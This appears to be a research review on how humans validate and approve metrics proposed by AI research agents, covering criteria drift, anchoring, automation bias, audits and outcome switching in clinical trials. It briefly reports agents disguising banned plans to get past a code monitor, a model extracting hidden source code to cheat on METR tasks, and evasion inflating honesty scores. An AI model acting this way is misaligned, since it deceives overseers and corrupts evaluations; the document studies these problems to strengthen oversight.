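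Nine professional developers used the tool for up to 40 minutes each. They started with a task in which a language model had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. Two developers graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and the other seven chose criteria first.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, began by failing any response that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more responses, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. A participant who was unsure how to treat hashtags said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

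All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the output, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. One meant only that the symbol shouldn't appear, so "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had "#Nike". Another meant that the model should leave Nike out altogether. EvalGen gave both of them the same test, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the first definition. If they had approved the written criterion without looking at graded examples, neither would have had a reason to object.

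Once the tests were finished, EvalGen showed the nine participants a table of every test's result on all 100 outputs. Eight mostly looked at outputs that had failed a test, to see whether the test was too strict. Only one read the table row by row, which is how a person would find bad outputs that the tests had passed. A person who checked a deception study's judge model as the eight did, before approving it, would find honest answers wrongly marked as lies, but not the lies that the model missed.

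The experiment had no comparison group, and the participants worked on somebody else's task for less than an hour. It shows that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is or whether people's later criteria were better than their earlier ones. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have stopped changing with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt produces different outputs. They point out that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they discover which mistakes students make.

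### The same judgement a few weeks later

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured how stable expert judgement is when the criteria stay fixed. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate two sets of seven research ideas in their own fields, a median of 23 days apart. Six ideas in each set came from an AI system. The seventh was a human-written idea based on a recent paper, and they used it in both sets without telling the participants. Participants rated each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

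The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance. Individual scores were much less stable. Their intraclass correlation, which measures how closely repeated ratings agree, was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The typical error in a single rating was about 1.6 points. A change between two ratings includes the error in both, so one person's score has to move by more than 1.96 × √2 × 1.6, or about 4.4 points, before anyone can be confident that their opinion has changed.

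Approval is usually a yes-or-no decision, and a simple calculation shows how this instability might affect it. Suppose a reviewer's scores follow a bell curve, the pass mark is set so that half of all proposals pass, and two readings of the same proposal have a correlation *r*. The share of decisions that differ between the readings is then

arccos(*r*) / π.

With *r* = 0.59, about 30% of the decisions would change. This figure is only an illustration, because definitions of deception may be easier or harder to judge consistently than research ideas, but a single signed approval could be much less settled than it appears.

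Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight people gave to each quality. This differs from the EvalGen result, probably in part because the Duke researchers received a fixed list of criteria while the developers had to work out their own. Written criteria may therefore keep reviewers looking for the same things without making their verdicts repeatable.

In the second half of the study, the team tuned an AI evaluator to match the first round of ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second round. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement disappeared once they allowed for the shift in people's ratings. That conclusion is uncertain, because the corrected difference of −0.16 points had a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the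 original gain of 0.29. Repeating an unchanged item is still a useful method. A laboratory could occasionally put a definition that its reviewers have already judged back among the new proposals and see whether they reach the same decision.

People who are given the same criteria don't always judge the same things. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people rated language models' answers over three rounds. They tended to merge separate criteria into a few general impressions. For instance, they treated an answer's depth as evidence that it was well grounded. They also relied on surface features such as length and the number of references. Even when they all gave an answer the same score, they sometimes explained the score differently. Two reviewers who approve the same metric may therefore believe it measures different things.

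### Approval before or after the results

If people can't fully state their criteria in advance, they may change their minds about a measurement they approved before seeing any outputs. A reviewer might agree that a model deceives when it states something it knows to be false, and then read an answer in which every sentence is true but the selection of facts is misleading. The reviewer could reasonably want to count that answer as deceptive, and holding them to the original wording would keep a definition they no longer accept.

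Waiting until the outputs are available creates the opposite problem, because the outputs usually reveal the results. Someone who has seen that the newly trained model often misleads by omission can find a principled reason to exclude omissions, and may sincerely believe it. In the EvalGen study, the fact that two people relaxed the rule about proper nouns doesn't show whether they had realised what they wanted all along or had lowered their standard to one the model could meet.

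Having many versions to choose from can mislead even a reviewer with no preference. Suppose a team could defend ten versions of a rubric, and each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement when there is none. If these chances were independent, at least one version would show an improvement about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Rubrics applied to the same answers tend to give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

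A team can reduce both problems by letting people refine the definition on one set of outputs, then freezing it and measuring the result on a set that nobody has read. The first set should mix unlabelled answers from the trained and untrained models, so that reviewers can't easily tell which version of the definition would favour the new method. The second set may still contain cases nobody anticipated. If a reviewer objects to one, the team can report the result under both the approved definition and a revised one, instead of quietly changing the definition it had approved.

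Revising a rubric also doesn't guarantee that the scores will change to match. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with written marking criteria. The researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion, left the conversation and the response unchanged, and checked whether the judge model reversed its verdict. It did so for only 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's.

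Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct. For example, a response that never mentions a doctor fails both "advises the patient to see a doctor" and "advises the patient not to see a doctor". Still, the rates are low enough that a person who corrects a rubric can't assume the correction had any effect. Running the revised rubric on a few answers whose marks should change would be an easy way to check.

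### Labels that move towards the suggestion

People who approve an agent's definition usually see it before forming their own view. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 online workers that tested how seeing a suggestion first affects human judgement. The main task was to label quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic, using 20 labels such as "stress, fear and uncertainty". Five people labelled each of 200 quotes.

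A control group worked without help. Other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, shown as a line of text, as text with a note that the suggestions came from AI, or already highlighted on the form. People in these groups could accept or ignore the suggestions.

| New York quotes | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between GPT-4's labels and those chosen by at least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
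| Overlap when all five people had to choose the label | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score, with the majority's labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones. GPT-4's labels were identical in the two columns, so its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 only because the people who produced the answer key had seen those labels first. The score and the count of quotes come from the group that saw plain text. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the community. Without them, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination, and with them it tied for second most common.

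Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions made people more confident but didn't save time, although the assisted groups had an extra question to answer for each quote. About 12% of the answers to questions that checked basic understanding were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups, so the assisted workers don't seem to have stopped paying attention. But the researchers chose these questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answers, so people could get them right and still follow the suggestion whenever a case was ambiguous.

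The assisted labels were not necessarily worse, since the unassisted workers often disagreed with one another and GPT-4 may have noticed themes that they missed. But the results show that agreement with an answer is poor evidence of independent endorsement when people have already seen the answer. Schroeder and colleagues add that researchers normally treat agreement between several people as a sign that labels are reliable, and showing all of them the same suggestion automatically raises that agreement. They also caution that experts, or people who know the community, might be harder to influence than online workers.

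A laboratory that wants to validate a judge model should therefore have people mark the transcripts before they see the model's marks. If staff only say whether they accept each of the model's marks, high agreement could partly reflect their willingness to go along with the model.

There is less evidence about AI-drafted rubrics and codebooks (lists of categories with rules for applying them). Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues in which analysts listed the topics in a set of texts. Analysts who saw a language model's list ended up with different topics than analysts who didn't. This task is closer to approving a definition than labelling is, because the analysts were deciding which categories should exist.

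In the EvalGen study, eight of the nine developers were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. One had expected fewer suggestions but, after deleting some, decided that the rest covered everything. Most participants hadn't written down their own criteria first, so the suggestions could have matched what they already wanted or shaped what they came to want. Participants also usually accepted the tool's choice between code and a judge model, even in the rare cases where it made little sense, such as using a language model to count words.

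### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, cites a standard definition that includes both commission errors, in which a person follows bad advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. A reviewer makes a commission error by accepting an agent's argument for ignoring evasive answers, and an omission error by never thinking about evasions because the agent's proposal doesn't mention them.

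*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

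| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well the radiologists would have done alone, and the gap between the two columns combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The error rate of 12 in 40 suggestions is also artificial. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial that found automation bias in physicians who used a modern language model for diagnosis, so the effect isn't confined to simulated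 products.

The conditions that make the bias worse are likely to be common in automated research. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and when they are near the end of a shift. The bias also seems strongest when the system's output indicates that a case is normal. An agent that usually proposes sensible metrics and reports no problems with the latest one would meet two of these conditions. Improving the agent could then make its remaining bad proposals harder to catch, even if they were no more subtle than before.

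*Check the box!*, which concerns AI in personnel selection, summarises attempts to reduce automation bias in flight simulators. People were less likely to rely on the automation uncritically when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Researchers also told some participants about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system, and these participants did better than a control group. Crews were as susceptible as individuals.

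The result for crews is a reason to doubt that a second reviewer adds much protection when both reviewers start from the same recommendation, although flying a simulated aircraft has little in common with reading a rubric. The second reviewer would probably contribute more by writing down how they would measure the construct before opening the agent's proposal. The reviewers could then discuss any specific differences between that definition and the agent's.

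### Eight researchers and 36 planted errors

Reviewers also have to find flaws in research that an agent has already done. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiscoveryAgent* with a system whose agents do research in rounds and record every step. A separate AI assistant, the audit agent, can search that record and answer a person's questions about it.

The team used AI to write a paper about one of the system's projects, which predicted how mutations affect proteins. Language models then proposed 75 ways to misrepresent what the code or logs showed. The team discarded duplicates and any that were too easy to find or that nobody could reasonably find in the time available, then inserted the remaining 36 into the paper.

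Eight machine-learning researchers looked for errors as they would when reviewing for a conference, timing themselves to a one-hour limit. Four of them, chosen at random, had only the paper and the code and were not allowed to use any AI tools. The other four also had the research record and the audit agent.

| | Paper and code only | With research record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
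| Planted errors found per person, out of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Reports that matched none | 20 | 19 |

According to the abstract, people with the audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as people without it. The arithmetic is correct, but the unaided group found only one planted error in total. If they had found three, the ratio would have been below five. Eight people can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so even if everyone in one group had done better than everyone in the other, chance alone would produce such a split about once in 35 times. The result is encouraging, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

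It's also unclear which part of the help mattered, because one group had both the full record and an AI to search it, while the other had neither. Luo and colleagues found that an AI auditor did much better with logs and code than with the paper alone, so the record may explain part of the difference between the groups. A real reviewer would probably also have a general-purpose chatbot, but no group in this experiment had one along with the paper and the code.

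The number of false alarms is unknown because nobody checked whether the 39 unmatched reports described real problems. Some may have, since an AI-written paper could easily contain mistakes that nobody planted. If all 39 were false, false alarms would make up 95% of the unaided group's reports and 58% of the aided group's. The audit agent didn't increase the number of unmatched reports, which was almost the same in both groups.

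The people with the audit agent still missed about 90% of the planted errors. Even if no two of them found the same error, the four together found at most 14 of the 36. People would probably do better with an ordinary mix of errors, because the team had removed the easy ones. But an hour with good tools was far too little time to establish that the paper was free of errors.

In a separate test, AI auditors did far better at a seemingly similar task. They received 50 claims from a research report, half of them altered, and had to decide which were misrepresented. The best auditor model's F1 score was 0.965 with the research record and 0.268 with only the report. The auditors knew which statements to check, whereas the people had to work out which parts of a paper might be wrong. People might also do better with a list of the choices that make up a metric than with a finished paper.

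Automation bias could make an audit agent's mistakes harder to catch, and four people are too few to measure that effect. But Queen and colleagues describe one participant who disagreed when the agent flagged a statistical inconsistency. The participant pointed to evidence in a figure, and the agent withdrew the claim.

### When the paper, code and logs agree

None of these experiments tested whether people notice that a study's metric has changed, or that it answers a different question from the one in the title. The DiscoveryAgent experiment comes closest, but its planted errors were all mismatches between the paper and the code or logs, which a person or an audit agent can find by comparing them.

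A study can use a badly chosen metric without any inconsistency between its plan, code, logs and paper. If an agent counts lies as a share of all questions, for instance, all four can describe the calculation accurately, so an audit would confirm that the agent did what it reported. The record may contain nothing that would prompt a reviewer to check whether the calculation fits the study's purpose.

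Another DiscoveryAgent project, a study of genes in human immune cells, includes a real case of this kind. In one round, the agent needed to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" counted as related. Those letters mark molecules found on the surface of cells and don't indicate common descent. The program presumably grouped the names as the agent intended, but the groups weren't gene families, and this undermined the round's conclusion.

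A computational biologist chose the hypotheses between rounds, and the mistake was found in a later audit. Further auditing showed that the agent had also used several definitions of whether a drug could target a gene. After the team settled on a single definition and accounted for how thoroughly researchers had already studied each gene, only the link with conventional small-molecule drugs held up. These cases show that experts with a searchable record can correct an agent's operational definitions, but not how many similar mistakes they missed.

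A direct experiment wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could give reviewers a question, such as whether training made a model more honest under pressure, along with an agent's proposed metric and some graded answers. Some reviewers would get a metric that answers the question. Others would get one that answers a similar but different question, with every calculation correct and every document consistent. Half of the reviewers could write their own definition before seeing the agent's, to test whether doing so makes them less influenced by it. Researchers could also measure how often reviewers reject the sound metrics.

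## What reviewers are shown and how objections are handled

When a study's plan, code, logs and paper all agree, a reviewer can spot a badly chosen metric only by comparing it with the question the study was meant to answer. Few documents and tools for reviewing AI research show the metric and the question side by side. Several have parts worth borrowing, but their makers have rarely tested whether they help anyone judge a measurement.

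### Mini-papers written before the results

In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues therefore required an agent to write a "mini-paper" about each method before training a model with it. The agent gives a title and a neutral abstract, explains why the failure arises and why the method should reduce it, and cites at least five earlier works. It also writes the training objective as an equation, lists the data source, training settings and any outside models it used, and declares that it used no benchmark data.

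The mini-paper reports no results because none exist yet. The system freezes the text under a permanent identifier and posts it unchanged when the score arrives, so the agent can't invent a rationale to fit the outcome. One monitor, running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code to check that the method doesn't use benchmark data or copy a stronger model. Another compares the mini-paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the paper omits a detail needed to repeat the run. Approval applies only to that exact code, so any edit requires a new approval before the method can be scored.

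Freezing a document stops an agent from changing its story later, but the agent can still write a misleading one at the start. A separate check after the runs flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in eight of these the agent had disguised a banned plan to try to get it past the monitor. One agent planned to defend training data that imitated a benchmark as "a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues intended the mini-papers for human readers, but don't describe testing how well people understand them or find errors in them.

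The mini-papers also document methods that are scored on metrics people had already chosen. In the published example, an agent explains how it will train a model to keep its answer when a user pushes back, but not why the benchmarks are a good measure of sycophancy. Each agent receives information about the metrics in a separate briefing. The briefing on hallucination, for example, defines the failure, describes each scored benchmark and states that refusing or hedging can't raise the score. A reviewer would have to check that claim separately for each failure, since MASK's published honesty score does rise when a model evades.

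One of the human researchers' proposals for reducing deception comes closer to what a reviewer of metrics needs. It requires that hedging not increase during training, because a model that stops expressing beliefs "would look safer while being less honest". The researcher included this requirement to protect the method, but it also describes a loophole in the metric.

### What a document about a metric would add

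A mini-paper for a metric would have to begin with the study's question and the decision that depends on the answer, then explain how the procedure scores each kind of output, including evasions. It would still help to freeze the text before the results are known and to have a monitor compare it with the code. The monitor could catch a program that drops evasions when the text says it counts them, but it couldn't determine whether dropping or counting them suits the question better. To judge that, a reviewer needs evidence that the score tracks the property it is meant to measure, a list of ways to raise the score without changing the behaviour, and cases where another reasonable metric gives a different answer.

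*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a form with several of these fields for metrics in explainable AI, the attempt to show why a model produced a particular output. Whoever creates a metric states the property it targets, its assumptions, the evidence for it, its known failures and the contexts where it should not be used. One field covers gaming risk. Another, "disagreement handling", is for stating which of two conflicting metrics should take priority in a given use, and why.

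The completed example covers a metric that tests whether an explanation has found the parts of an image that matter to a model. The procedure masks those parts and records how far the model's confidence falls. The risk listed in the gaming-risk field is that an explanation could score well by choosing parts whose removal makes the image look unnatural, which would lower confidence for the wrong reason. This is specific enough for a reviewer to investigate, for instance by filling the gaps with something more natural and checking whether the score stays high.

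The form is only a proposal, based on problems that Gipiškis and Kurasova found in eleven surveys of the field. They suggest that a language model could fill in the factual fields and leave the ones that need judgement, such as gaming risk, to the author. If an agent designed the metric, however, the agent is the author and would fill in the fields where a reviewer most needs an independent view. The reviewer could write down how they would game the metric before reading the agent's answer. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) has a similar template, with fields for the construct, the evidence of validity and the uses to avoid. Neither form covers what should cause people to reconsider an approval.

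Even for existing benchmarks, much of the information a reviewer would want isn't public. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects published results for 635 benchmarks and shows what each report omits. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the tool looks for. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so they couldn't be checked against anyone else's. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time.

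The tool also replaces a single score with a path from a family of benchmarks down to the subset of questions and the scoring rule. This would help a reviewer see what a score labelled "honesty" includes. Reuel and colleagues have run the tool on more than 100,000 results and interviewed 12 potential users, but that doesn't show whether people judge metrics better with it. Published reports seldom record the decisions made before an evaluation runs, so the tool leaves out most of them, even though someone approving a metric has to review them.

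### A dashboard for AI-written papers

Someone responsible for a hundred studies also has to decide which ones to open. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a set of linked charts to help with that decision. Pal and Mueller applied it to the first 103 papers from FARS, an automated research system that started in February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers in just over 417 hours. An AI reviewing service had already scored and criticised each paper. AIMC shows how the scores, topics and criticisms vary across the collection, but it doesn't check the papers' claims.

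In one chart, criticisms for weak comparisons with other methods, missing related work and too little statistical testing were more common among papers that scored below 5 than among those that scored 5 or more. Another chart shows that papers with tests on only one task, dataset or domain became more common over time. Checking for such narrow testing could help a reviewer find some flawed definitions, such as a measure of honesty that relies on a single type of question.

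Most flawed definitions would probably not show up in the charts. The criticisms come from an AI reviewer, so if it accepts a flawed definition without comment, the charts don't show the flaw. The scores don't separate the papers much either, because 75.7% of the scores fall between 5 and 6.

The chart used to recommend papers for expert attention could direct people away from a shared flaw. It plots each paper's novelty against its impact, and papers high on both are recommended. A paper's novelty is the average, across its keywords, of 1 divided by the number of papers in which the keyword appears. If a paper's three keywords appear in 1, 2 and 10 papers, its novelty is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. If each appears in 20 papers, its novelty is only 0.05. Twenty studies that used the same faulty honesty rubric would probably share many keywords, which would lower their novelty and make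 experts less likely to read them. The impact axis has a more basic problem, because "impact" is just the AI reviewer's score.

A view of the whole collection is still the natural place to look for shared definitions. Pal and Mueller designed AIMC so that people can substitute other measures. A chart that grouped studies by rubric and denominator would show which results depend on the same choice. They say that domain experts haven't yet formally evaluated the tool, and that errors in AI-written papers and AI-written reviews may compound.

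Comparisons with human reviewers give some reason for this concern. In *MLReplicate* (2026), people assessed ten AI-written papers that an automated pipeline had accepted, and were "markedly more critical" than the pipeline. The gap may be exaggerated, because the people knew that AI had written the papers, and papers selected for one reviewer's approval tend to fare worse with another. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI and human reviews broadly agreed on many of the limitations of their two agent-written papers. But both papers were rejected, so the comparison couldn't show whether AI reviews would also recognise good work. An AI review may therefore be a useful list of things to check, but a favourable one is a poor reason to skip reading the paper.

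### Flagged decisions and smaller summaries

Bowkis and colleagues suggest requiring agents to point out the important decisions in their work. They also mention structured deliberation such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They offer these as possibilities rather than tested solutions, and expect such measures to be insufficient because human judgement is limited.

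An agent can flag a decision only if it recognises that the decision matters. If it treats removing evasive answers as routine data cleaning, it won't tell the reviewer. A laboratory could avoid relying on the agent's judgement by requiring an entry for every layer of the operational definition. The Delphi method could help with disputed entries because reviewers first answer separately, which would reveal disagreements that a meeting about the agent's proposal might hide.

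Bowkis and colleagues also propose "compactification", in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent reads only these studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the new studies are scored on how well it predicts them. People could then read a few studies closely instead of skimming hundreds.

This would save a lot of reading, but the score rewards a summary for preserving the original conclusions, even if they are wrong. If fifty studies used a rubric that rewarded evasion and therefore wrongly concluded that honesty had improved, a summary that repeated the mistake would score well. The summary would also need to show reviewers the rubric and some borderline answers.

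### Three scores for the same model

The nonprofit METR (2026) gave a good example of how to present rival definitions in its June post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

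| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results.

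The three treatments answer different questions. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves two legitimately, cheats on five and fails three. It solves 20% within the rules, gets credit for 70% if cheating counts, and solves 40% of the five tasks on which it didn't cheat. The last figure may be misleading if the model cheats mainly on the hardest tasks. (Clinical researchers call the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate its estimand.)

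Evasive answers require the same choice. In the invented honesty example, the trained model's success rate is 80% if evasions count as successes, 50% if they are excluded, and 20% if they count as failures.

METR also draws a conclusion that doesn't require choosing among its three figures. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believes GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. But OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. Showing every rival result is a weaker safeguard if the developer can prevent publication.

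Readers can miss some problems with a metric even when they see several versions of the number. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons, so that readers can see where equal increases in the number don't represent equal progress.

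### An illustrative review record

The record below illustrates these ideas with the invented honesty example, and nobody has tested its form. The reviewer works from 200 practice answers, half from the model before training and half from the model after training, with nothing to show which is which. The team will measure the final result on new questions.

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Original question | Did training make the model more willing to tell the truth under pressure? |
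| Decision that depends on it | Whether to use the trained model in a shop's customer service chat |
| Agent's proposed measure | Share of all answers that aren't lies |
| Treatment of evasions | Counted as successes, like true answers |
| Practice answers | 80 true, 60 lies, 60 evasions |
| Scores under rival measures | Answers that aren't lies: 70%. True answers among committed answers: 57%. True answers among all answers: 40% |
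| Where the measures disagree | On the 60 evasions only |
| Sample transcript A | A customer asks whether a phone's battery is replaceable. The model knows that it isn't, but advises reading the manual |
| Sample transcript B | To the same question, the model replies only that customers praise the battery life, which is true but misleading |
| Sample transcript C | A customer asks when a neighbour's parcel will arrive. The model knows, but declines for privacy reasons |
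| Easiest way to game the measure | Train the model to evade |
| Permitted uses | Agent's measure: only as "rate of avoiding outright lies". True answers among all answers: to answer the original question |
| Uses not permitted | Calling the agent's measure "honesty", or applying either measure to agents with tools |
| Events that reopen approval | A change to the questions, rubric, judge model or aggregation; a new use; a kind of answer the rubric doesn't cover; a new sample in which more than a quarter of evasions are justified |

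The reviewer should write down the original question and a preferred measure before opening the agent's proposal, because of the results of the experiments on suggested labels. The sample transcripts are all evasions because only evasive answers can help anyone choose between the measures. The reviewer objected to the agent's measure, so the permitted uses are narrower than the agent requested.

### Working through the objection

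There is some evidence that people reject measurements designed by AI. METR's November 2026 update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new AI evaluations in one of its tests, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Approving a metric requires a similar kind of review, but because the staff rejected every design, the result can't show whether they would have distinguished a subtly flawed design from a sound one.

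Someone must also have the authority to act on an objection. In the system described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a person approves the instructions for a run, and a research agent develops its own questions. The agent receives a critique of its five best candidates and decides which points to adopt, so an objection can't stop a bad study. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents didn't rethink the premise of their data or methods in response to critical reviews, and handled disagreements between reviewers badly. A person should therefore decide whether to uphold an objection to a definition.

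That person needs to know which conclusions would change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), shows this well. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some estimates rest on very few attempts. The post recalculates the results under other assumptions. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. The objection therefore matters much more to someone who relies on a particular model's horizon than to someone who relies on the trend.

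In the invented example, the reviewer argues that the agent's measure doesn't answer the original question and proposes measuring true answers as a share of all answers. The two measures agree on 140 of the 200 practice answers and disagree on the other 60, which are all evasions, so the team takes a random sample of 20 evasions. Two people who haven't seen how either measure marked the answers read the full conversations and judge whether the model was willing to tell the truth. They find 12 plain dodges, 5 answers that mislead with true statements and 3 justified refusals. If justified refusals count as acceptable, the reviewer's measure is right on 17 of the 20 and the agent's on 3.

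The person responsible adopts the reviewer's measure for the original question and requires the team to report justified refusals separately. A colleague objects that the measure penalises proper refusals and could encourage training that makes the model reveal private information. The record includes this objection in the colleague's own words, along with the condition for reopening the decision, which is that more than a quarter of the evasions in a new sample are justified. The objection should be taken seriously because, with only 20 cases, the true share of justified evasions could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

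The team then freezes both measures and tests the two models on new questions. Suppose the counts match those in the original example, so the agent's measure rises while the reviewer's falls from 60% to 20%. Even if the team counted every justified refusal as a success, 40 of the 60 evasions would have to be justified for the trained model just to match its earlier 60%. That is two-thirds, well above the 38% at the top of the plausible range. The colleague could therefore be right about the measure's flaw and still agree that the training didn't make the model more truthful.

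The laboratory could enforce renewed approval as Anthropic's system does for methods, by tying each approval to an exact version of the questions, rubric, judge model and aggregation. After a small edit, such as correcting a typo in the rubric, it could rescore the 20 evasions and some clear lies and true answers. If any mark changed, a person would have to review the definition again; otherwise, a brief confirmation might be enough. The team should keep these answers hidden from the agent, which could otherwise learn to change how the rubric treats other answers while leaving these marks the same.

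## Clinical trial evidence on changed outcomes and substitute measures

Tying an approval to an exact version of a definition only helps if somebody later compares that version with what the researchers report. Medical researchers have tried this on a large scale. They are expected to enter a clinical trial's outcomes (the things they will measure, such as deaths within a year) in a dated public registry before the first patient enrols. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required this registration for publication in its member journals. The primary outcomes are the main test of whether the treatment worked, and the rest are secondary.

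A trial's outcome serves the same purpose as a metric in an alignment study. If the primary outcome in the published paper differs from the one in the registry, the question has probably changed. Anyone can discover this by comparing the two documents, so researchers can count changed questions across many studies. Alignment research has no comparable record. Anthropic's pre-result mini-papers come closest, but they fix only an agent's method and not its metric.

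### Missing and added outcomes

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes reported in each paper with those its researchers had set before the trial began, using the trial's protocol if a suitable one was public and its registry entry if not. They judged the papers against CONSORT, a reporting guideline that listed all five journals as endorsers. CONSORT lets researchers change an outcome as long as the paper discloses the change and gives reasons, so the team counted disclosed changes as correct.

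The trials had 97 primary outcomes between them, and the papers correctly reported 74 (76%). For 13 trials, the paper left out at least one primary outcome. The papers reported only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes, but they added 365 outcomes, about five per trial, without disclosing that they were new.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. This figure may overstate the problem, because an extra secondary outcome counted the same as a missing primary outcome, and the team deliberately didn't judge whether a change affected a trial's conclusions. The 13 trials with a missing primary outcome are more worrying. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median share of trials with a primary outcome discrepancy was 31%. Eight of those studies assessed the direction of the changes, which favoured statistically significant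 results in half the trials.

Some trials still change their primary outcomes after registration. For *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues drew a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Of these, 69 were registered in advance, and 24 of those had substantive changes to their primary outcomes. Only 37 of the 130 (28%) were both registered in advance and published with no substantive discrepancy in their primary outcomes. A single researcher extracted the data, so some judgements may be wrong. A registry also can't reveal changes in trials that are registered late or never.

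### How journals and authors replied

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a short, factual letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 (online only) |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
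| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
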